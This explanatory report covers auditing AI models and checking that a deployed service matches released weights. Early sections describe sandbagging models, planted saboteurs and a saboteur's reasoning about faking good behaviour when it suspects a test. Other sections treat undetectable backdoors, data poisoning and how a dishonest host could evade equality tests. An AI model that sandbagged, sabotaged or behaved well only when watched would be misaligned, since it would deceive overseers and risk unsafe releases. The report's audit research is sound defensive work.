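Further training helps against sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the investigators.

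The investigators had 160 working hours to question the models and apply probes to their activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After receiving another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

Training on a single correct answer brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. This training was less useful for detecting sandbagging because it sometimes improved the harmless models too. But a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because they can train it on a few examples and measure what it can do afterwards. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that learned to hide their abilities in another way.

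Faults that a model doesn't hide are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher working with an AI agent correctly classified all five in under two hours. The agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its thousands of test conversations included clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but its summary and average scores did not reflect them. The researcher found these examples by reading the most suspicious conversations.

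All these games are weakened by the fact that researchers planted the faults, usually with brief extra training. Faults that arise in normal training may be spread more widely through the weights and be harder to find. The investigating agents have also improved quickly, and AuditBench used a fairly small one, Claude Haiku 4.5. So the success rates are better evidence of which tools help than of the chance that a good team would find a real fault today.

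### Why testers can't prove that a behavior is absent

If testers find nothing, the model may have no hidden behavior, or they may not have tried the right input. More testing will not always settle which. In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that testers who can only query it have no realistic chance of finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, which much of the internet also relies on. Only someone with a secret key can produce an input that activates the backdoor, and finding one without the key is at least as hard as forging a signature.

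That proof gives no guarantee against testers who have the weights, since they might notice the added part. The same paper has a stronger proof for some simple networks, which shows that no practical method can tell a network with a backdoor from one without a backdoor, even given the weights and all the training data. This proof assumes that another mathematical problem is hard, as cryptographers believe, and it applies to particular training methods that are much simpler than those used for today's language models. It therefore doesn't show that a backdoor in a language model would be undetectable. But if the assumption holds, no practical scanner can find every backdoor in every network.

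Checks on a model's origin could help here. In the stronger construction, the dishonest trainer uses the declared data and method and changes only the random numbers that training starts from. Exact replay, as used for Open-1B, should expose the change because auditors recalculate every random number from a declared starting value.

Replay doesn't help against poisoned documents in the declared data, and an attacker may need few of them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor was simple, making the models write gibberish after a certain phrase, and the researchers did not show that 250 documents would be enough for much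 larger models or more complicated behavior. Among the 332 million documents used to train Open-1B, 250 would be about one in 1.3 million.

People who search the training data for poisoned documents may not recognize them. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which the poisoned text did not have to appear word for word in the training data. Developers also sometimes publish web addresses instead of the documents, and the pages at those addresses can change.

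Backdoor scanners examine a finished model, some using only its answers and others using its weights. Zingg and colleagues report that both types have worked in experiments. But scanners often miss poisoning that has no trigger phrase and changes the model's behavior more generally. Finding a backdoor is useful evidence because testers can try the suspected trigger and see what happens. If a scanner finds nothing, the model probably has no backdoor of the types the scanner was built to detect, but it could still have other types.

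A mathematical proof could in principle rule out a behavior for every possible input, including those nobody would think to try. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They also showed that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so the work may grow exponentially with network size.

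A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model must never do. "Changing the applicant's sex never changes the recommendation" is exact if the loan application has a box for sex. If applicants also write a letter, someone would have to define every way a letter can reveal the writer's sex.

### What test votes can show about a voting machine

Election officials have tested voting machines with made-up votes since the early 1900s, when the machines had levers and their counters sometimes jammed. All fifty states require this procedure, called logic and accuracy testing. *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (Walker, Bajaj and colleagues, 2022) describes how officials feed each machine a set of marked ballots shortly before an election and check whether it reports the expected totals. In a good test, each candidate in a race gets a different number of votes. If every candidate got five, the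 totals would look right even on a machine that had swapped two names.

These tests are good at catching honest mistakes. Walker and colleagues list three counties, including DeKalb County in Georgia, that announced wrong results between 2019 and 2022 because someone had set up the machines incorrectly. Better testing would probably have prevented all three errors. But malicious software could detect the test and miscount votes only on election day. Rivest and Wack also mention that some machines run the test on separate software, so officials never test the program that will count the real votes.

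Parallel testing takes place on election day, so software can no longer detect the test from the date, but it might still change only certain voters' ballots. *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes*, by Philip Stark and Ran Xie, works out what it would take to catch such software. It might change votes only for people who use large type or who take a long time over a particular race. To catch it, testers would have to vote in the same variety of ways as real voters.

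Stark and Xie considered software that altered 5 percent of the votes. To learn enough about how people use the machines, officials would have to monitor more than a million voters in each jurisdiction in minute detail, but the median American jurisdiction has fewer than 3,000 voters. Even with perfect knowledge of voters' habits, officials would need more tests than a typical jurisdiction has voters.

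People who test AI models have a big advantage over election officials who test voting machines, because they can copy the weights, run millions of tests and start again from exactly the same state. But they have even less hope of covering every kind of input, since a language model accepts any text and a voting machine accepts only a limited set of choices. People may also disagree about whether a model's answer was right, whereas the right result of each test vote is known in advance. Like election officials, testers of AI models also have to worry that the system will behave differently in a test.

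### Models that can tell when they are being tested

Language models can learn to recognize tests from ordinary training, because test questions often look artificial, whereas a voting machine can recognize a test only if a programmer writes code for it. In 2025, Joe Needham and others showed several leading models a mixture of test conversations and real ones from 61 collections. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This ability has become more common in newer models.

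A model that recognizes a test could act differently because of it, as one of the saboteur models in Anthropic's auditing game shows. When an employee without the necessary authority ordered it to release another AI model, its written reasoning included the question "Is this real or a test?" and the point that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for actual sabotage later. It then refused, and someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behavior.

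Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic measured how often a language model acting as a judge mistook an invented test conversation for a real one. In tests of whether coding agents cheat, the rate rose from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent when the researchers let the testing agent use real instructions, tools and code. The judge was still right about two-thirds of the time, and in very dramatic scenarios the task itself revealed that the conversation was a test. Most outsiders also lack such material, because it belongs to the businesses that use the model being tested. They may have the weights of the bank's loan model without ever having seen a real application.

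Access to weights also gives testers a way to deal with models that behave differently when they recognize a test. In 2025, Tian Tian Hua and others trained a model to do this, then steered its activations so that it behaved as it would in real use, even when the prompt made clear that it was being tested. Testers couldn't do this through an interface that returns only answers. However, the researchers already knew what behavior the model was hiding, and an outside tester would have trouble telling whether steering had worked on an unfamiliar model.

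### Which faults many testers find

The "many eyes" argument is strongest for faults that occur fairly often and that people can recognize. A large community also tries things that no single laboratory would. Its members speak different languages and know different trades, which helps them notice when a model censors more in Chinese than in English or writes worse code for customers in Tibet. Outsiders have no commercial reason to hide an embarrassing result. When someone reports a fault in published weights, others can check it on the same file, so they don't have to take the finder's or the developer's word for it.

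More testers help much less if they all run the same public benchmarks, because they will all miss the same faults. They also help less as a fault becomes rarer, because any sample of tests is less likely to trigger it. If a backdoor has a well-chosen trigger, even a huge number of testers may make no difference.

Suppose the loan model approves anyone who lists one obscure employer. A tester with the weights could submit an application for each of the million companies in a business register, which would take less than twelve days at one application per second. The weights help here because a company that sold access by the question might notice the test and stop it. But if the trigger also required a particular whole-dollar loan amount between $1 and $50,000, the tester would have to try 50 billion combinations, which would take almost 1,600 years at the same speed. A few more conditions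 would make the search impractical, however many testers took part.

Many testers also produce many false alarms. In the study of stroke models, GPT-6 Astra found nearly every planted flaw but also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed the check they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but too small to count, but 15 percent of the 1,089 described problems that weren't in the model. A developer who receives thousands of reports like these has to find out which ones matter.

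Faults found in open-source software usually get repaired, since a programmer can change a few lines and send out an update. Zingg and colleagues point out that models have no equally reliable remedy. A little extra training may remove a fault or only hide it better, and full retraining is expensive. People who have already downloaded the weights may never hear about a corrected version. Attackers can study the weights too, and some of the attacks they develop also work on closed models. A published fault is still useful to a bank choosing a model, because the bank can pick a different one or avoid using this one for the cases it handles badly.

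## Whether the system in use is the one that was released

Outsiders' findings about a set of weights help the bank's customers only if the bank uses those weights. Businesses usually pay a hosting company to run a large model instead of running it on their own machines. The claim that the bank's system is the released one therefore depends on both the host, which may change the model, and the bank, which may add its own instructions, filters and tools.

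### How a service can differ from the published weights

Most changes a host might make to a released model save money. A host can store each weight with fewer digits (quantization) so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. According to *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a host might also compress the intermediate results that the model keeps while it writes, remove some of the weights, train the model further to give it a bias, or add a hidden system prompt that serves the host's commercial goals. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a busy host may send some requests to a different version of the model that has spare capacity. Hosts can make any of these changes later without telling customers.

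Some differences between the released model and the one in use are accidental. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that for weeks a bug in its service had kept Claude from choosing the most likely next word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and caused obvious mistakes in code. If a developer can overlook such a fault in its own model, a host that serves dozens of other companies' models can too.

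### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

When Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The launch announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. LMArena's operators, also quoted there, responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

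LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The low rank doesn't prove that the model was poor, since the scores were close together and some older models ranked above newer, widely used ones. But anyone who chose Maverick because of the earlier score of 1417 had relied on a test of a different model. LMArena could correct that misunderstanding within days because it had the released weights and could test them in the same way.

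### Companies that serve Kimi K2

Many companies host Kimi K2, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that the model's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. It published a test that focuses on tool calls, the requests a model writes to other programs such as search engines. According to EvalScope's guide to the test, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot has already run on its own service and compares when the model calls a tool. The resulting similarity score reaches 100 percent only if the host's model calls tools in exactly the same cases as Moonshot's.

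Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts scored only 61 to 72 percent. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from November 15, 2025, in which the Kimi K2 Thinking model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,703 on the hosting company Fireworks' service, 13 percent fewer. The model made 1,984 on Moonshot's faster service, so even the developer's two services did not behave identically.

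Much of the variation seems to have come from mistakes. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot reported when it released Kimi K2.6 that it had traced many odd benchmark results to wrong settings for how the model picks its words. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, written by a user of that serving program, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, a file that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. Comparing only the weights would not have revealed this difference. Moonshot also found subtler discrepancies that it called "widespread", and expanded its test to six checks, which take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

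Moonshot has an interest in these results, because it competes with the hosts it tests and has used the results to recommend its own service. It also compares the hosts with that service. If Moonshot quietly ran an improved version, hosts that served the published weights faithfully would look worse than they were. A skeptic can check for this by running the published weights and comparing them with Moonshot's service.

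### X's recommendation code

The social network X has repeatedly published code for the system that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. The first release, in 2023, left out key settings and the models' weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an early analysis by a researcher named Messing, who found figures showing that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Messing warned that outsiders still couldn't use the release to explain the feed without the missing parts.

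X published a new version in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). In May X added a small trained model that outsiders could run. In July Musk promised to publish all of X's code, although earlier offers of transparency had fallen short (Hutchinson 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). The August 13 release included the working ranking values and the code that filters posts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it.

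The repository page of X (2026) gives the formula that uses these values:

score = sum of (value of each action × predicted chance that the user takes it)

Suppose a like counts 1 and a copied link counts 40. If a user has a 10 percent chance of liking one post and a 0.1 percent chance of copying its link, the post scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. A second post with chances of 5 and 0.3 percent scores 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 and ranks higher, though the user is half as likely to like it. Outsiders can read and criticize this rule, but the predicted chances come from a model called Phoenix. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the weights of the live version of Phoenix among the things X did not publish. The small model from May may predict different chances, so outsiders can't calculate why a particular user saw a particular post.

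Outsiders also can't tell from the files whether X's servers run the published code. Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a review would test the claim directly, at least for the servers examined and the time of the review. In August X also announced a tool to tell users whether its systems had limited the reach of their posts, according to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. Many users care more about that than about the code, but they have to rely on X for the answer.

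### Comparing a service with the published weights

Customers of a host can't inspect its computers, but they can ask questions and read the answers. A single answer proves little, because even an honest service rarely gives the same long answer twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore ask whether two whole collections of answers could have come from the same source. Their test has five steps:

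1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Run the published weights on a trusted machine and collect about ten answers to each prompt.
3. Send the same prompts to the service, with the same settings, and collect as many answers.
4. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same word or character. Average these counts for pairs within each collection and for pairs that take one answer from each.
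5. Calculate the distance between the collections and compare it with the distances that chance alone produces.

The distance in the last step is:

distance = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

If both collections come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be about zero. Suppose two reference answers match in 8 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers. If a reference answer and a service answer also match in 8 positions on average, the distance is 8 + 8 − 2 × 8 = 0, but if they match in only 6, it is 8 + 8 − 2 × 6 = 4.

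To check whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the distance again. The tester repeats this shuffle a thousand times to see how large the distance gets when there is no real difference. If fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the service is running something other than the released system.

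In trials on models that Gao and colleagues altered themselves, the test had a median chance of 77.4 percent of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words). It could also detect a small amount of extra training on computer code, even with prompts unrelated to code. They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the published weights, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost a dollar or less in fees.

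Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed this connection and said they had not shown the results to any of the companies before publication. The test also does not show what a host changed or whether the answers got worse. On a set of programming tasks, services that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate.

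### How a dishonest host could pass

The test depends on the host treating the tester like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could exploit this. It could recognize well-known benchmark questions or frequently repeated prompts, send those to the real model, and send the rest to a cheaper one. It could also use the cheaper model for only a random share of requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a large Llama model's answers with those of a compressed version, the equality test did no better than chance.

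Simpler checks are even easier to fool. If a tester asks a model for its name, a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" can change the answer. Benchmark scores also barely change when a lower-precision version replaces the original model. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test, and a version with 8-bit numbers scored 77.8 percent.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect partial replacement by using the published weights to calculate how surprising each returned answer is. An honest host with unusual settings makes all its answers a little more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for that shift. A replacement model leaves individual answers that still look very odd after the adjustment. The method counts these answers and compares the total with what the real model produces under 16 to 19 combinations of ordinary settings.

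In 13 of 16 cases, the method had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting, with 200 requests, that a tenth of the answers came from another model. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had no chance when Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. For each of the 26 ordinary honest services, no more than 7 percent of audits gave a false alarm. But the method almost never detected when one service mixed in longer answers from the previous release of the same model. A host that wanted to cheat would probably choose a closely related model like that one.

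These tests also define "the same model" differently. Mei and colleagues accept compressed weights as legitimate, whereas Gao and colleagues count most compression as a change. A bank that promises to run the published weights "unaltered" might pass one audit and fail the other, so a claim to be running a particular model should state the number format, settings and system prompt as well as the model's name.

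### Recomputing answers

A stricter check is to repeat the calculation, but as with training, rounding can make the results differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely word, and produced 80 different answers. A checker therefore has to tolerate small numerical differences while still detecting a different model.

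In TOPLOC, the host keeps a fingerprint of the model's activations as the model generates text. Because rounding affects small activations but not large ones, the fingerprint contains only the 128 largest from the last layer, in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the published weights over the finished text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. Checking is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method always detected a different model, prompt or number format. Karvonen and colleagues found it less reliable at detecting slight compression.

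They also point out a more serious gap. The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A host could write "reject" itself, run the real model on that answer and provide a valid fingerprint.

DiFR closes this gap by also checking the choice of words. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total comes next. The random numbers all follow from a starting value called a seed. If the customer sets the seed, a checker can calculate the same random numbers and measure:

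gap = highest total − total of the token the host returned

The gap is zero if the host returned the token that the checker expected. Over 98 percent of tokens matched in tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Rounding occasionally produces a small gap when two tokens are nearly tied, while a different model produces more gaps and larger ones. The method distinguished 4-bit compression from ordinary rounding error almost perfectly after 300 tokens, and it usually needed a few thousand tokens to detect smaller changes.

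The host does no extra work, and the customer can decide afterwards which answers to check. This removes the main weakness of the statistical tests, because a host that doesn't know which answers will be checked can't run the real model only for those. But the host has to let customers set the seed, and it has to choose words by a procedure that the checker can copy. If customers can't set the seed, they can check only answers for which they asked the model to always pick the most likely word, and a dishonest host could run the real model for those requests alone.

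### Trusted hardware and proofs

Attested hardware works for serving a model as well as for training one. The chip signs a measurement of the serving program and the weights, so the customer doesn't have to repeat the host's work. Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on one Nvidia GPU. The protection reduced output by 15 percent for a single user and by 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests, a load closer to a busy host's.

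They consider this the most robust defense against a host that swaps models, but customers must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host, and the host has to agree to it. The serving software must also be public, or customers won't know what the signed measurement should be. The signature covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the bank's filter runs on another machine and changes "approve" to "reject", the signature will still be valid.

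A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the host or the chip maker, but it is slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. An answer of 2,000 tokens would therefore take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. A one-word loan decision would take about half an hour, which might be acceptable for a few disputed cases. But if the model is published, a checker can rerun the calculation in seconds.

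| Method | What a pass shows | Reported cost | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test | The answers to the test prompts resemble those of the published weights | Under $1 in fees per audit | That the host treats testers like other customers |
| API-TAIL | Few of the sampled answers came from a clearly different model | Under $0.16 in fees and 2 to 8 GPU-minutes | The same, and that the list of honest settings is right |
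| TOPLOC | The right model processed this text | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and a quick rerun | That the model, and not the host, chose the words |
| DiFR | The right model, prompt and settings lead to these words | A quick rerun, and no extra work for the host | The checker's own copy of the model and software |
| Attested hardware | The signed program and weights ran in the protected area | 3 to 15 percent less output | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
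| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | About 30 minutes per token | The cryptography, and the translation of the model into equations |

DiFR is the best choice for an open-weight model whose host cooperates, since it takes little compute and doesn't require a third party. If the host doesn't cooperate, customers can use only the statistical tests.

### The value of a reference copy

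The first four methods in the table work for outsiders only because they can run the published weights themselves. Customers of a closed model can compare this month's answers with last month's and learn that something has changed, but they can't tell whether either version is the one the developer tested and described. Being able to check a model's identity is a stronger argument for open weights than the July letter's argument about examining behavior, because outsiders can do at least some behavioral testing through a paid interface, but they can't check identity without something to compare the model with.

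Releasing the weights also makes the check more necessary, because anyone can then host the model, well or badly. Moonshot concluded from its experience with Kimi K2 that quality becomes harder to control as weights become more open and there are more ways to deploy them. Customers who lack the hardware to run a reference copy will have to rely on a university, a testing company or a competitor to make the comparison.

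A bank that uses a released model to screen applicants could hire someone to check that its system runs that model. A rejected applicant couldn't do the same check, because applicants can't send the model 200 test prompts, set the random seed or see the instructions the bank added. If the bank has trained the model further on its own customers' data, the developer's published weights are no longer the right ones to compare against, and only the bank has the new weights.

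### What a match leaves unproved

Even a perfect match shows only that the system follows its specification. Similarly, GAO's firmware check in Sarasota County could not recover the missing votes. If the published loan model has a backdoor that approves anyone who lists a certain employer, a checker who reruns one of those applications will get the same approval and find no discrepancy.

An auditor can also reproduce a model's output exactly and still miss a fault that lies outside the model. Suppose the bank's scanner reads an applicant's income of $41,000 as $14,000, and the model recommends rejection. The bank has kept the prompt, the seed and the answer, and an auditor who reruns the published weights finds that every token matches. The auditor would have to look at the applicant's pay slip to discover the mistake.

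## What records an audit of AI results would need

An auditor can use the pay slip to catch the misread income because the bank's software didn't produce the slip. Ballot audits rely on paper for the same reason. Auditing an AI system's results this way requires someone to collect similar evidence while the system is in use, since nobody can recover it from the weights afterwards.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair. It is insufficient because code is hard to analyze, and in machine learning it shows how a system learned but not the rule it learned. Even people who know the rule may wonder whether the operator applied it to them. Disclosure is often unnecessary because an operator can use cryptography to prove certain facts about a program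 while keeping the program secret. Publishing weights releases the learned rule, but in a form nobody can read, and it leaves the other problems unsolved.

### Software independence for AI

Rivest and Wack defined software independence for voting systems. The following adaptation to AI is a proposal, not an established standard:

An AI system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in the model or the software around it cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the results that matter.

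The system is strongly software-independent if people can also correct wrong results from the records, without making everyone apply again.

An election audit checks one result, the winner, but a bank has to specify which results its claim covers. A few altered decisions hardly affect a claim about the share of rejected applicants who deserved approval. But if the bank promises that each applicant's decision is right, a single altered decision makes that false, so checking a sample is not enough.

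The bank also has to say how anyone would detect an error, since Jamroga and colleagues showed that software independence makes sense only together with a stated set of audits. In a version of Rivest's thought experiment, an attacker secretly replaces the loan model with one that rejects every tenth qualified applicant from one district. A loan officer could find the pattern by deciding the cases again from the applicants' original documents, but nobody could show which rejections were wrong if the bank had kept only the model's decisions and written reasons.

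An outcome-based audit tests a claim about an AI system's results against outcome records, whatever software produced the results. An outcome record states what the system decided and what the right result was. It must be durable, and the system must not be able to alter it without detection.

### Requirements taken from ballot audits

An audit needs an agreed definition of a correct result. Bernhard and colleagues call an election outcome incorrect if it differs from what a perfectly accurate hand count of the paper would show, and everyone knows this standard before the vote. For a loan decision, "correct" could mean that the bank applied its written policy properly to the true facts, or that it approved the people who would repay. A rejection can meet one definition and fail the other. Kroll and colleagues note that lawmakers often leave rules vague on purpose, while a program has to be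 exact, so people can still argue about whether the program does what the law requires. The bank should choose a definition before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose whichever one makes it look best.

**An audit needs evidence that the system did not produce.** Ballot auditors read the paper ballots, not scanned images of them. Auditors of the loan model likewise need the pay slip or the employer's confirmation, not the model's summary of them. This is harder if the bank's chatbot fills in the application form, because customers may not check it carefully, just as few voters carefully check a ballot printed by a machine.

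An audit needs a complete list of cases, because a sample drawn from the bank's own files can never include an application that its system lost. Election officials compile a ballot manifest and compare the number of ballots with the number of signatures in the poll book. The bank could give each applicant a signed, numbered receipt before the model receives the application. An applicant with a receipt but no file could then prove that something went wrong. Bernhard and colleagues call a voting system with this property "collection accountable". Complaints can't replace a full list because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, people who check only their own cases can't expose favorable treatment of others or find discrimination, which shows up only across many cases.

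**A commitment to the results before the draw.** Election officials publish their tallies before they roll the dice. The bank can't publish its customers' loan files, but it can publish a cryptographic commitment to each one, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a sealed envelope. The bank runs each file through a formula that produces a short code and a secret opening key. It publishes the code, perhaps in a newspaper, where everyone can see the date. The code reveals nothing about the file. After the draw, the bank gives the auditors the selected files and their keys, and the auditors check that they match the codes. In practice, nobody could find a different file that matches a published code.

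A dishonest bank could still publish a meaningless code or destroy a key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish this and assume the worst about the missing file, as courts may do when someone destroys evidence. Under this rule, auditors would count every file the bank can't open as an error.

**Safe custody.** In one audit that Jamroga and colleagues describe, if someone has disturbed the seal on a ballot box, officials interview everyone who had custody of the box and examine every ballot for signs of forgery. The bank's logs need similar protection. Kroll and colleagues warn that logs are ordinary files, which intruders often rewrite to hide what they did. Operators therefore often send important logs to a separate computer with restricted access. Auditors can use a published commitment to detect any change made after publication, but not to detect that a pay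 slip was already false when the bank sealed the file. An AI agent with permission to edit customer files could cause this problem, so someone should store the original documents where the agent can't change them.

An audit also needs a way to correct errors. A ballot audit can lead to a full hand count. Similarly, if a sample of loan files contains too many errors, the bank should review all its rejections, not just fix the ones in the sample. Bernhard and colleagues also require that an audit never overturn a correct outcome. Loan reviewers make mistakes too, so they should go back to the documents before they reverse a decision. These requirements don't settle how many files reviewers need to check or who can make the bank act on the findings.

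Kroll and colleagues describe how an operator could commit separately to its decision rule, the facts of an applicant's case and the decision, then publish a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule to those facts gives that decision. Outsiders would not see the rule or the applicant's data, but they would learn that the operator had followed its rule. The proof could also show that the decision would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different.

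Kroll and colleagues call the aim procedural regularity, meaning that an operator applies the same announced rules in every case. They acknowledge that the rules may still be bad. The recorded facts may also be wrong. If the scanner misreads $41,000 as $14,000, the bank will commit to $14,000 as the applicant's income, and the proof will still be valid. Cryptography can establish what the bank recorded and when, but someone has to compare the record with the pay slip to catch the error.

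### A proof that needed no access to the model

Some AI results already contain nearly all the evidence an auditor needs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, a closed model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

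The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
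3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

None of these checks involved Claude's weights, and publishing the weights would not have made the proof more certain. Mathematicians had also agreed in advance on what would count as a correct result. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. The auditors didn't need a sample, because computers could check the whole proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, one of the independent checkers, took about 28 minutes.

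People who accept the certification still have to trust the formal statement. If Mathlib had defined the hypothesis wrongly, Alpöge would have proved a different statement. Similarly, Kroll and colleagues point out that proving software correct shows only that the program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong.

Anyone auditing the results also has to trust the checkers. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people discovered several in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

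Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, because two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The checkers ran on an exported copy that contained only the proof being checked, so malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them.

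Sutherland, of MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anyone can download the proof and run the checkers without Claude, so a skeptic who objects that Anthropic's AI helped to check its own work can repeat the checks independently. Jamroga and colleagues justify trust in election audit software in the same way, arguing that a doubter can rewrite it from scratch if its inputs and purpose are public. A software-independent audit may therefore use plenty of software, as long as people don't have to trust the software under audit.

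### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Few AI systems produce results that a computer can check so completely. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

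Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The company, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), says two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterward.

Physicians then review only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to them. ABC News puts the sample at 10 percent of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly reviews. To reach each new stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

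The pilot is a real outcome-based audit, and the physicians can carry it out without the model's weights. Nolla measures success mainly by whether physicians agree with the AI, and reports that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. But physicians may also disagree with one another, and the pilot could measure how often, because two of them review each early case independently. Agreement with physicians in 95 percent of cases would be a good result for the AI if the two physicians agree with each other only that often, but much less impressive if they agree on nearly every case. It would also help if the physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, since they may otherwise approve a prescription they wouldn't have written themselves.

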